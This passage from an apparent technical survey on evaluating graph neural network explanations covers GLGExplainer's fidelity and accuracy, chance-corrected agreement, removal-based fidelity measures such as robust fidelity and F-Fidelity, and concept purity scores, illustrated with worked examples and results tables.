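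3. A small GNN converts each piece into a list of ten numbers, called an embedding. Training moves pieces with a similar role close together.
4. The method learns a few prototypes, which are points in the same ten-dimensional space, and assigns each piece to the nearest one. The pieces assigned to one prototype form a concept.
5. For each graph, a list of ones and zeros records which concepts occur in it. A logic network, a small neural network designed so that people can extract formulas from it, learns to predict the GNN's class from this list. The small GNN, the prototypes and the logic network all train together.
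6. The method collects every list for which the logic network predicts a given class. It joins the concepts within a list by "and", and the lists by "or".

Azzolin and colleagues used two prototypes for the mutagenicity data. One came to represent nitro groups and the other everything else. A molecule with a nitro piece and a ring piece has the list (1, 1), a molecule with only a nitro piece has (1, 0), and one with only a ring piece has (0, 1). The formula labels the first two mutagenic and the third not mutagenic, so it amounts to "contains a nitro group".

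A surrogate that distinguishes only three kinds of molecule cannot match every prediction. Suppose 40 of 100 molecules have a nitro group, and the GNN classifies 36 of them as mutagenic. It also classifies 15 of the other 60 as mutagenic, perhaps because of their fused rings. The best possible surrogate labels the 40 mutagenic and the 60 harmless, which gives a fidelity of (36 + 45)/100, or 0.81. The formula does not explain why the GNN classified those 15 molecules as mutagenic.

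The threshold in the second step also affects the surrogate. For two of their three datasets, Azzolin and colleagues cut the ranked list of edges at the first score that differed by at least 40% from the one before it. For mutagenicity, they chose the threshold that gave PGExplainer the best F1 against the annotated motifs. The expert annotations therefore influenced the surrogate, because tuning the threshold to keep nitro groups makes a formula about them more likely.

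### Fidelity and accuracy of the same explainer

Azzolin and colleagues calculate fidelity by comparing the logic network with the GNN, and accuracy by comparing the extracted formulas with the true labels. For accuracy, a graph counts as wrong if it satisfies no formula or satisfies the formulas of two classes.

Besides mutagenicity, they used two datasets. BAMultiShapes contains 1,000 random graphs with up to three shapes attached: a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the shapes and to class 0 otherwise. The hospital network records face-to-face contacts in a geriatric ward in Lyon, and the task is to tell whether the person at the centre of a small contact graph is a doctor or a nurse.

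| Dataset | Split | Fidelity | Accuracy of the formula | Accuracy of the GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | Training | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| BAMultiShapes | Test | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Mutagenicity | Training | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mutagenicity | Test | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Hospital | Training | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hospital | Test | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The table doesn't report how often the formula matches the GNN, which is the number a reader of the formula needs most. On the mutagenicity test set, the formula was right for 79% of the molecules and the GNN for 86%. Given only those two figures, the formula and the GNN could agree on anywhere from 65% to 93% of the molecules.

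An experiment by Azzolin and colleagues shows that the logic network's fidelity can't substitute for this number. The fourth step assigns each piece entirely to one prototype. When they allowed partial assignments instead, the logic network still imitated the GNN well, but the extracted formulas matched less than half as well as before. The network had used information in the partial assignments that a formula of ones and zeros cannot express.

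### Following the model or following the labels

A surrogate that learns from a fairly accurate GNN might describe the true labels instead of the GNN. Azzolin and colleagues argue that GLGExplainer avoids this because its fidelity is higher than its accuracy on all three training sets, by 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03. On the test sets, the gap is 0.02 for mutagenicity and zero for the other two.

A little algebra helps to interpret these gaps. On inputs that the GNN classifies correctly, matching the GNN and matching the label are the same thing. On its mistakes in a two-class task, a surrogate that matches the GNN misses the label, and the reverse. If e is the GNN's error rate and q is the share of its mistakes that the surrogate repeats, then

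fidelity − accuracy = e(2q − 1).

Fidelity is therefore higher than accuracy exactly when the surrogate repeats more than half of the GNN's mistakes. On the training sets, q is about 0.83 for BAMultiShapes, 0.65 for mutagenicity and 0.69 for the hospital network. On the test sets, it is 0.57 for mutagenicity and 0.50 for the hospital network. The GNN made too few mistakes on the BAMultiShapes test set for an estimate. These values are probably too high, because the accuracy figures are for the formula, which is penalized whenever it gives no clear answer.

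A q of 0.50 doesn't prove that the surrogate ignored the GNN. If its errors on the hospital data had been independent of the GNN's, it would have repeated only about 15% of the GNN's mistakes, and its fidelity would have been about 0.75 instead of 0.85. But errors are rarely independent, because some inputs are hard for any classifier. A better test is to train the same surrogate on the true labels and measure its fidelity to the GNN. Only the amount by which the original surrogate's fidelity exceeds this control's is evidence that it learned something specific to the GNN.

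Etemadyrad and colleagues applied GLGExplainer to their brain-imaging networks and reported the same two scores on the test sets. The GNN accuracies here are for the version they trained with concept-based explanation supervision and plain gradients.

| Task | Fidelity | Accuracy of the formula | Accuracy of the GNN | Estimated share of the GNN's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, structural | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.838 | 0.56 |
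| Age, functional | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.759 | 0.46 |
| Autism | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.744 | 0.48 |

Fidelity is lower than accuracy on two of the three tasks, which would count against the surrogate there according to Azzolin and colleagues' argument. Etemadyrad and colleagues interpret the results more favourably, concluding that the explainer accounts for the true labels and also captures the GNN's behaviour. They cite the accuracy of the formulas as evidence that the formulas match the model, but accuracy compares the formulas with the labels, so it can't show this.

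The formulas are also more accurate than the GNN on every task, by 5 to 7 percentage points. A surrogate that learns only from a GNN's answers can sometimes beat it, because a simple rule may smooth out erratic mistakes, but a gap this large is surprising. If the scores describe the same people and the same network, the surrogate was right in about 79% of the cases where it disagreed with the GNN about sex. The true labels may have leaked into the surrogate's input. The local explanations are gradients for a particular class, and if the researchers computed them for each person's true class, they would have contained a clue to the answer. The gap could also arise if the scores come from different training runs.

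The formulas for autism show why fidelity and accuracy can differ. The formula for one class requires both concept 0 and concept 1, while the formula for the other requires concept 2. A person whose brain graph contains only concept 0 satisfies neither formula and counts as an error in the accuracy score. The logic network still predicts a class for that person, so fidelity may be unaffected.

Other surrogates have also matched the true labels more closely than they matched the model. *EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) tested two programs that learn logical rules from examples a GNN has classified as positive or negative. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules stored as a knowledge graph, the rules from one program, EvoLearner, matched the GNN on 69.4% of the test molecules and the true labels on 71.8%. PGExplainer, which returns subgraphs instead of rules, matched the GNN on 75.6% and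 the labels on 60.3%. Sapkota and colleagues attribute EvoLearner's result to the structure of MUTAG, which researchers often use to test logical methods. The program will tend to learn the chemistry instead of the GNN's errors if a short logical rule fits the chemistry better.

### Formulas that repeat a model's mistakes

Individual mistakes can be stronger evidence of fidelity than averages. In BAMultiShapes, the rare graphs with all three shapes belong to class 0, but the GNN misclassified every one in the training set. The formula that Azzolin and colleagues extracted also puts these graphs in class 1. A surrogate that had learned the true labels would have put them in class 0, so here it evidently followed the GNN.

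One weakness of this evidence is that Azzolin and colleagues rewrote the formula to make it readable. None of the nine original clauses for class 1 combines more than two concepts. One concept was a mixed group of pieces that each contained at least two shapes, and they replaced it with the shapes it contained. The clause with all three shapes apparently comes from this replacement. The test set also contains no graphs with three shapes, so the surrogate's test fidelity of 0.96 does not include the best evidence that it follows the GNN.

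*GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. Its method explains how a GNN classifies the nodes of one large graph. It selects typical nodes of each class and has a large language model write a short program that recognises similar nodes, then revise the program after seeing where it disagrees with the GNN. In a dataset of users on a question-and-answer site, inactive users connect mainly to active ones. The extracted rule described inactive users as surrounded by other inactive users, yet it had a fidelity of 0.92. Armgaan and colleagues inspected the GNN's predictions and found that it also labelled the neighbours of inactive users inactive, so the rule matched the GNN's predictions even though it misdescribed the actual users.

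This doesn't establish why the GNN labels a user inactive, though. The rules can use the classes that the GNN predicts for a node's neighbours. Since a GNN mixes information between neighbours, it often gives them the same class, so a rule can predict the GNN's output for a node from its neighbours' classes without identifying what in the data led to it.

### Correcting for chance

If a GNN labels 90 of 100 molecules harmless, a surrogate that always predicts "harmless" has a fidelity of 0.90. Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier for pairs of annotators, also corrects for chance agreement between a model and its surrogate. Here the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.90. The observed agreement is the same, so kappa is 0.

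Suppose another surrogate labels eight molecules mutagenic, and the GNN agrees on six of them. The surrogate also matches the GNN on 88 of the 90 molecules that the GNN labels harmless. Its fidelity is 0.94, only slightly above the constant surrogate's 0.90, but its kappa is 0.63 rather than 0. Another option is to calculate fidelity separately for each class that the GNN predicts and average the results, which gives 0.50 for the constant surrogate and 0.79 for the better one.

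Sapkota and colleagues don't report kappa, but their precision and recall figures are enough to estimate it and the score from always giving the same answer. BGS is a dataset of rock units from the British Geological Survey.

| Dataset | Explainer | Fidelity | Fidelity of a constant answer (estimate) | Kappa (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | EvoLearner | 0.694 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| MUTAG | PGExplainer | 0.756 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
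| BGS | EvoLearner | 0.538 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| BGS | PGExplainer | 0.703 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

EvoLearner's fidelity is much higher on MUTAG than on BGS, but its kappa is about the same on both. On BGS, it matched the GNN less often than a constant negative answer would have, because it classified far too many rocks as positive. Its kappa is still above zero because those rocks included nearly all the ones the GNN classified as positive, and a constant negative answer would identify none of them. BGS has only about 150 labelled rock units, so small differences there may be noise.

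Chance agreement is less of a concern for the hospital network, because Azzolin and colleagues balanced the two classes. If the GNN's predictions are also balanced, a constant surrogate would score about 0.50, and a fidelity of 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. The autism data are nearly balanced too, so their fidelity of 0.78 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56.

### Scoring the formula that people read

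Readers can't interpret a formula such as "P0 or P3" until they see what P0 and P3 look like, usually through a drawing of one typical subgraph for each. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, argue that fidelity should be measured on the rules as represented by these drawn subgraphs. Their measure, data-grounded fidelity, checks whether the subgraphs occur in a test graph, applies the rules and compares the result with the GNN's prediction. It weights the results by class and counts a graph as a mismatch if the rules give no answer or more than one.

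GLGExplainer scored only 39.0% on mutagenicity and 31.1% on BAMultiShapes on this measure. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.81 and 0.96 that Azzolin and colleagues reported, because the GNNs were different and the earlier scores were for the logic network. The low scores were partly due to conflicting rules. In the mutagenicity formulas that Geng and colleagues extracted, the subgraph for one class was contained in a subgraph for the other, so any molecule with the larger subgraph satisfied the formulas for both classes.

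Their own method, LogicXGNN, scored 81.4% and 82.7% on the same two datasets. Its rules come from decision trees, which always give exactly one answer, so it never incurs the penalty for ambiguity. It may have had another advantage, because each of its building blocks combines the shape of a node's neighbourhood with a pattern in the GNN's internal activations. If the test evaluated them in that form, LogicXGNN's rules used the GNN's activations, while the competing methods used only the drawn subgraphs.

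The same experiments include an example of chance agreement. GraphTrail, an earlier method, scored exactly 50% on a dataset of compounds labelled by whether they cross from the blood into the brain. Its subgraphs were chemically impossible, so they matched no molecule and every molecule received the default class. This agreed with the GNN on every molecule the GNN had assigned to that class and on no others, which gives 50% when both classes have equal weight.

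Armgaan and colleagues also scored final formulas instead of an intermediate network. Across eight datasets, the fidelity of their rules was between 0.78 and 0.93. GLGExplainer produced no formula on three of the datasets, ran out of memory on another three and scored 0.22 and 0.30 on the last two. However, it was designed for whole-graph classification, so Armgaan and colleagues had to adapt it by treating each node's neighbourhood as a separate graph.

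### Agreement for different reasons

Even a perfect fidelity score would not show that the final formula relies on the same evidence as the GNN. Suppose 50 of 100 test molecules have both a nitro group and three fused rings, and the other 50 have neither. If the GNN responds only to the rings, the rule "contains a nitro group" still has a fidelity of 1.0. In a new collection where 20 of 100 molecules have one feature without the other, its fidelity falls to 0.80. This drop could not have been predicted from the original test results, where kappa was also 1.0.

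Azzolin and colleagues' results show that fidelity can be high even when the concepts are inadequate. When they allowed only two prototypes on BAMultiShapes, the logic network still predicted the GNN's output with a fidelity of 0.93 on the validation set, compared with 0.95 for six prototypes. Two concepts are too few to distinguish houses, grids and wheels, so a formula built from them cannot express which pairs of shapes put a graph in class 1.

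Fidelity can also be high because the surrogate's input encodes the model's prediction. GLGExplainer receives local explanations, which PGExplainer produces using the GNN. A local explainer could highlight an oxygen atom whenever the GNN predicts "mutagenic" and a carbon atom whenever it predicts "harmless", regardless of what the GNN used to make the prediction. A surrogate could learn this pattern and reach a fidelity of 1.0 with the formula "oxygen means mutagenic". Azzolin and colleagues suggest that fidelity could indirectly measure the quality of local explanations. It can reveal explanations that carry no information about the prediction, but it would give the explainer in this example a perfect score.

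Researchers can guard against some of these problems by testing the surrogate on inputs that separate the competing explanations. For the nitro rule, these would be molecules that have a nitro group or fused rings, but not both. Researchers don't need to know whether these molecules are mutagenic, because fidelity measures agreement with the GNN, not with true labels. However, they have to think of the competing explanation first, and the GNN may behave on molecules unlike its training data in ways that it never does on ordinary ones.

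## Fidelity measured by removing or keeping the important parts

Papers on GNNs also use "fidelity" for removal fidelity, which doesn't involve a surrogate. If an explanation correctly identifies the parts of the input that the model relies on, removing those parts should change the model's output a lot, and keeping only those parts should hardly change it.

### Fidelity+, Fidelity− and the characterization score

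Let f(G) be the probability that the model gives to a class for graph G, and let E be the explanation, a subgraph of G. Then

Fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without E)

Fidelity− = f(G) − f(E alone),

and researchers average both over the test graphs. Suppose a GNN gives the example molecule a probability of 0.9 of being mutagenic. The probability falls to 0.3 without the nitro group and to 0.8 when only the nitro group remains. Fidelity+ is then 0.6 and Fidelity− is 0.1. Li and colleagues interpret a high Fidelity+ as a sign that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fidelity− as a sign that it is sufficient.

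The characterization score combines the two in a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, it is

2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−),

which gives 0.72 for the example. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so an explanation has to be both necessary and sufficient to score well. This can be too strict. A GNN that detects benzene rings may give the same answer for biphenyl with either of its two rings missing. An explanation that marks one ring is then sufficient but not necessary. Both fidelities are 0, and so is the characterization score.

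Some studies count changed predictions instead of changes in probability. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of necessity as the percentage of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed, and the probability of sufficiency as the percentage for which the explanation alone gives the original prediction. With a threshold of 0.5, the example molecule counts towards both. If removing the nitro group had lowered the probability only to 0.55, the molecule would not have counted towards necessity.

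The text benchmark *ERASER* uses two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the marked words, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, so a lower sufficiency score is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives both formulas in its comparison.

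The names vary between papers here too. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fidelity+, although *ERASER*'s sufficiency corresponds to Fidelity−. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as a measure of how quickly the prediction rises when the important features are added one at a time to an empty input.

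None of these calculations uses the expert's annotations, so they can't measure how well an explanation agrees with them. If the GNN responds only to the molecule's fused rings, an explanation that marks the nitro group has a Fidelity+ near 0, however well it matches the annotation. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore reports plausibility and fidelity in separate tables.

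The fidelity formulas also don't account for the explanation's size. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an explanation containing the entire graph gets the best possible scores. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of similar size.

### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to removal fidelity is that the model learned from whole graphs, so its output for a graph with parts removed may mean very little. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with MUTAG, where the accepted explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a nitro group with two bonds. A GNN trained on whole molecules has probably never processed a graph that small.

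This distortion can make an explanation's score too good or too bad. Suppose the GNN gives a probability of about 0.3 to any molecule that has been split into pieces. Cutting almost any bond outside the rings would then produce a Fidelity+ of 0.6, whether or not the GNN normally relies on that bond. A correct explanation could also have a poor Fidelity− because the GNN's prediction is unreliable for a nitro group without the rest of the molecule.

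In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) as a remedy for images. It removes the pixels that an explanation method marks as important, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. Retraining ensures that images with gaps are no longer unfamiliar input, but Rong and colleagues showed in 2022 that the shape of the gaps can reveal the class. If an explanation method always marks a round patch on images of cats and a long one on images of snakes, the new model can tell the classes apart from the gap alone. ROAR also requires a new model for every explanation method.

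### Removing less

Zheng and colleagues leave the GNN unchanged and remove fewer edges. Their robust version of Fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ instead of removing them all. For Fidelity−, they keep the entire explanation and keep each of the other edges with probability α₂. They average the results over many random removals. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary measures. Setting α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 means no edges are removed, so every explanation scores 0.

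Their experiments used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9. When the explanation for the example molecule is its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, the ordinary Fidelity− test gives the GNN only those two bonds, while the robust test gives it about 17 of the original 19. However, the robust Fidelity+ test would leave both nitrogen–oxygen bonds in place 81% of the time, so the average drop is small and takes many samples to estimate.

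Zheng and colleagues tested the measures on four datasets with known motifs. They started from the correct motif, removed up to 90% of its edges and added up to 90% of the edges outside it. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the explanation's distance from the motif. As the explanation gets worse, Fidelity+ should fall and Fidelity− should rise, so the ideal correlations are −1 and +1 respectively.

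| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
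| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Ordinary Fidelity+ was nearly unrelated to the quality of the explanation in four of the eight cases. The robust measures ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven cases, but in reverse for GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed to classify whole graphs, generalises poorly to the nodes of this dataset.

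That result also shows that the test assumes the network relies on the motif. Distance from the motif measures agreement with a gold standard, so it can validate a measure of faithfulness only if that assumption holds. If GIN had learned something else on Tree-Grid, a measure that ranked explanations by their distance from the motif would have ranked their faithfulness to GIN incorrectly.

### Fine-tuning a copy of the model

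Removing even a small part of an input can disrupt a fragile model, and 10% of a very large explanation is still a lot to remove. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), written a year later by much of the same team, addresses both problems. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of each input. Because the missing parts are random, they can't reveal the class as they can in ROAR, and one copy is enough to test every explanation method. The test then removes a random selection of the marked parts, but never more than β of the whole input. Suppose an input has 100 parts, the explanation marks 60 of them and β is 0.1. A test that would otherwise remove half of the marked parts then removes 10 instead of 30.

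Their main experiments cover images, time series and text. They took explanations from established methods and added increasing amounts of noise, assuming that noisier explanations are worse. The table gives the rank correlations for Fidelity+ on two image datasets; −1 is again ideal.

| Dataset and explanation method | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
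| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary fidelity mostly rated the noisier explanations higher, and only F-Fidelity put them in roughly the right order. The choice of measure mattered less for text, where ordinary fidelity already ranked the explanations correctly on sentences from film reviews.

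Zheng and colleagues also show how the score could be used to find the right size for an explanation, which ordinary fidelity can't be used for. Suppose 30 of the 100 parts matter equally, the explanation method ranks them above the rest, and the test removes half of the marked parts but at most ten. As the explanation grows from one part to 20, the test removes more important parts, so the score rises. Between 20 and 30 parts, the test always removes ten important ones, so the score stays level. Beyond 30, some of the ten are unimportant, so the score falls. The right size is therefore where the score starts to fall, but only if the method ranked the parts correctly.

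F-Fidelity has two weaknesses as a test of faithfulness. The fine-tuned copy is a different model, and it may have learned to use the fused rings whenever the nitro group is missing. Removing the nitro group would then affect the copy less than the original. The scores also count correct predictions, so a good explanation of an error can lower Fidelity+. If the model labels a harmless molecule mutagenic because of its rings, removing the rings may correct the mistake, and the molecule then contributes −1 to Fidelity+.

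### Comparison with random removal

Another way to allow for unfamiliar inputs is to compare the explanation with random cuts of the same size. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues do this in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which presents a framework for scoring GNN explanations without a gold standard. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they want explanations to reflect the model rather than human labels, and they leave checking explanations against domain knowledge to future work.

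The framework has four measures, including time, stability and effective compactness. Time is how long an explanation takes to produce, and stability is how similar two explanations of the same prediction are when the method runs twice. Effective compactness is the number of changes, made in order of importance, needed to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100. Each change either removes an edge or replaces a feature's value with one from a typical example of another class, which keeps the values realistic.

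Pertinence is the share of steps at which this sequence of changes has lowered the output further than the same changes made in random order. Suppose the prediction changes after four removals, with outputs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.4 after each one, while a random order gives 0.85, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.6. The explanation's order gives a lower output at three of the four steps and ties at the other, so its pertinence against this random order is 0.75. The final score averages over at least 30 random orders.

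Nerini and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five datasets and generated about two million explanations. These are some of their average results for classifying nodes.

| Explanation method | Edge pertinence | Feature pertinence | Edge removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.61 | 39.6 |
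| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 |

They recommend Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, because it does about as well as Integrated Gradients in roughly a hundredth of the time. GNNExplainer identified important features well but ranked edges barely better than random.

GraphMask's 0.43 may be no worse than random, because ties count against the explanation. If 14% of the comparisons were ties, a random order would also score 0.43. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this problem, yet in their guidelines they advise rejecting explanations that score below 0.5. Stability is easy to achieve. An explanation that gives every edge the same score is perfectly stable, and six of the eight methods scored 1.00 simply because they involve no randomness.

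The random baseline partly answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs. If the output fell only because edges were missing, removing edges in random order would lower it just as quickly. But two graphs missing the same number of edges can differ in how unfamiliar they are. An explanation's top edges may all surround one node, so removing them isolates it, while random removals are usually spread across the graph.

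### Why the measures rank explanations differently

Better handling of unfamiliar inputs would not make all measures of faithfulness agree. Shanklin and colleagues describe each measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use one altered input. Comprehensiveness removes the marked parts and favours a large drop in the output, while sufficiency keeps only the marked parts and favours a small drop. Explanation infidelity uses many altered inputs and averages the squared difference between the change in output that the importance scores predict and the actual change.

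Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form and constructed a case in which these three disagree. The model in this case has four features, and each explanation gives them importance scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the two highest-scoring features. The values are rescaled so that the model's original output is 1.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
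|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each measure gives its best score to a different explanation, and two ways of combining the measures also give different results. The characterization score is highest for features 2 and 3 (0.48, against 0.46 for features 3 and 4), but subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives features 3 and 4 the higher score (0.25 against 0.10). This artificial example shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are.

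Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims. A set of marked features could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough for the prediction, and the explanation does not specify which. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for.

Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet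 correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the applicant would not know from the notice to check it.

Comprehensiveness would favour a different notice, the one citing late payments and credit use, because changing those two lowers the score by 7, while changing late payments and inquiries lowers it by 5.5. But Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend choosing reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

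## Concept purity

A formula built from concepts makes sense to a reader only if each concept stands for one kind of thing. Concept purity tests this, but the name refers to two different measures. A perfect score is 0 on one and 1 on the other.

### How clustering forms concepts

To form concepts, an explainer first represents each item as a point in a space where similar items should lie close together. It then groups the points into clusters, each of which is a concept. In GLGExplainer, the items are pieces of local explanations, and each piece joins the cluster of its nearest prototype.

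*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) instead clusters nodes, by applying k-means to their vectors from the GNN's last message-passing layer. K-means starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. To show what a concept looks like, *GCExplainer* draws the nodes closest to its cluster's centre, each with its neighbours up to n steps away. The user chooses k and n.

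The clustering algorithm affects which nodes count as similar. One dataset, BA-Shapes, is a graph of 700 nodes in which 80 five-node "houses" are attached to a random base graph. K-means grouped nodes with the same role in different houses, such as the bottom corners. Two other algorithms grouped neighbouring nodes from a single house, so their clusters described one place in the graph rather than a general pattern.

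In *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, Teufel and Friederich (2024) use a clustering algorithm that searches for dense regions of points, so they don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. None of these methods needs the names of the motifs to form clusters, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the members of a cluster belong together.

### Purity as graph edit distance

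Magister and colleagues call a concept pure if the subgraphs that represent it are identical. They measure purity with graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another. A change can add, remove or relabel a node or an edge. Identical graphs have a distance of 0, and the distance has no upper limit.

Suppose a concept's three most typical members are two plain houses and a house with one extra node attached. The plain houses are identical, so the distance between them is 0. Turning either one into the third graph takes two changes, adding the node and adding its edge. The average distance over the three pairs is 1.33.

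These are the average scores for BA-Shapes with different numbers of concepts and different sizes of neighbourhood.

| Number of concepts (k) | Neighbours up to 1 step | Up to 2 steps | Up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

Two steps are enough to show a whole house, and Magister and colleagues preferred this setting. The better score in the last row, 0.000, is probably misleading. Edit distance takes a lot of computation, so they compared only the three members closest to each centre and left out subgraphs with more than 15 nodes. Three-step neighbourhoods take in much of the base graph, so few concepts may have remained in that average.

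The score also favours small drawings, which can't differ as much. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, with 20 concepts, it was 2.056 for one-step drawings and 9.000 for two-step drawings. Magister and colleagues nevertheless found the two-step drawings more informative, because only those showed which users were reacting to a topic and which were experts answering questions. They advise using purity together with the drawings and the user's judgement.

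### Purity as the share of the most common label

Azzolin and colleagues replaced edit distance because of its cost. An exact calculation may have to consider a huge number of ways to match the nodes of two graphs. For two graphs of 15 nodes, there are about 1.3 trillion one-to-one matchings. Their version requires only counting:

purity of a cluster = members with the cluster's most common label / all members.

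This makes it practical to score every member of a cluster instead of three, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. However, every local explanation needs a label, and the score depends on how fine-grained the labels are. A nitro group and a nitro group with one extra carbon have an edit distance of 2, but they count as identical if both are labelled "nitro". Subgraphs with different labels count as a complete mismatch, even if they differ by a single edge.

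The score also depends on the number of clusters. Suppose six of ten local explanations have the label X, two have Y and two have Z. Putting all ten in one cluster gives a purity of 0.6. Putting each in its own cluster gives the maximum purity of 1, although this groups nothing.

If one X has its own cluster and the other nine explanations share another, the purities are 1 and 5/9 (about 0.56). Their plain average is 0.78, well above 0.6, even though the clustering has hardly changed. Weighting each cluster by its size gives (1 + 5)/10, or 0.6. Azzolin and colleagues report the plain average, so a tiny cluster counts as much as a large one.

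Splitting a cluster never lowers the weighted average purity, but it can lower the plain average. Suppose 90 explanations form a pure cluster and the other ten form a mixed cluster, five with one label and five with another. The plain average is 0.75 and the weighted average is 0.95. If the mixed cluster splits into two groups of five, each with a three-to-two majority, the plain average falls to 0.73 while the weighted average rises to 0.96.

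### GLGExplainer's results

Azzolin and colleagues measured purity on the test sets of the three datasets described earlier. The table gives the average over clusters for their best run and the standard deviation between clusters.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Purity | Standard deviation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
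| Hospital | 4 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The mean purity for BAMultiShapes is 0.87, but a standard deviation of 0.24 across six clusters means that at least one cluster has a purity of about 0.5 or less. This is probably the mixed cluster, whose members each contain at least two shapes. Such pieces occur only in class 1, so this cluster is very useful for predicting the class. A concept with low purity is harder to name but may still be important.

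They also varied the number of prototypes and measured purity on the validation sets.

| Number of prototypes | BAMultiShapes | Mutagenicity | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

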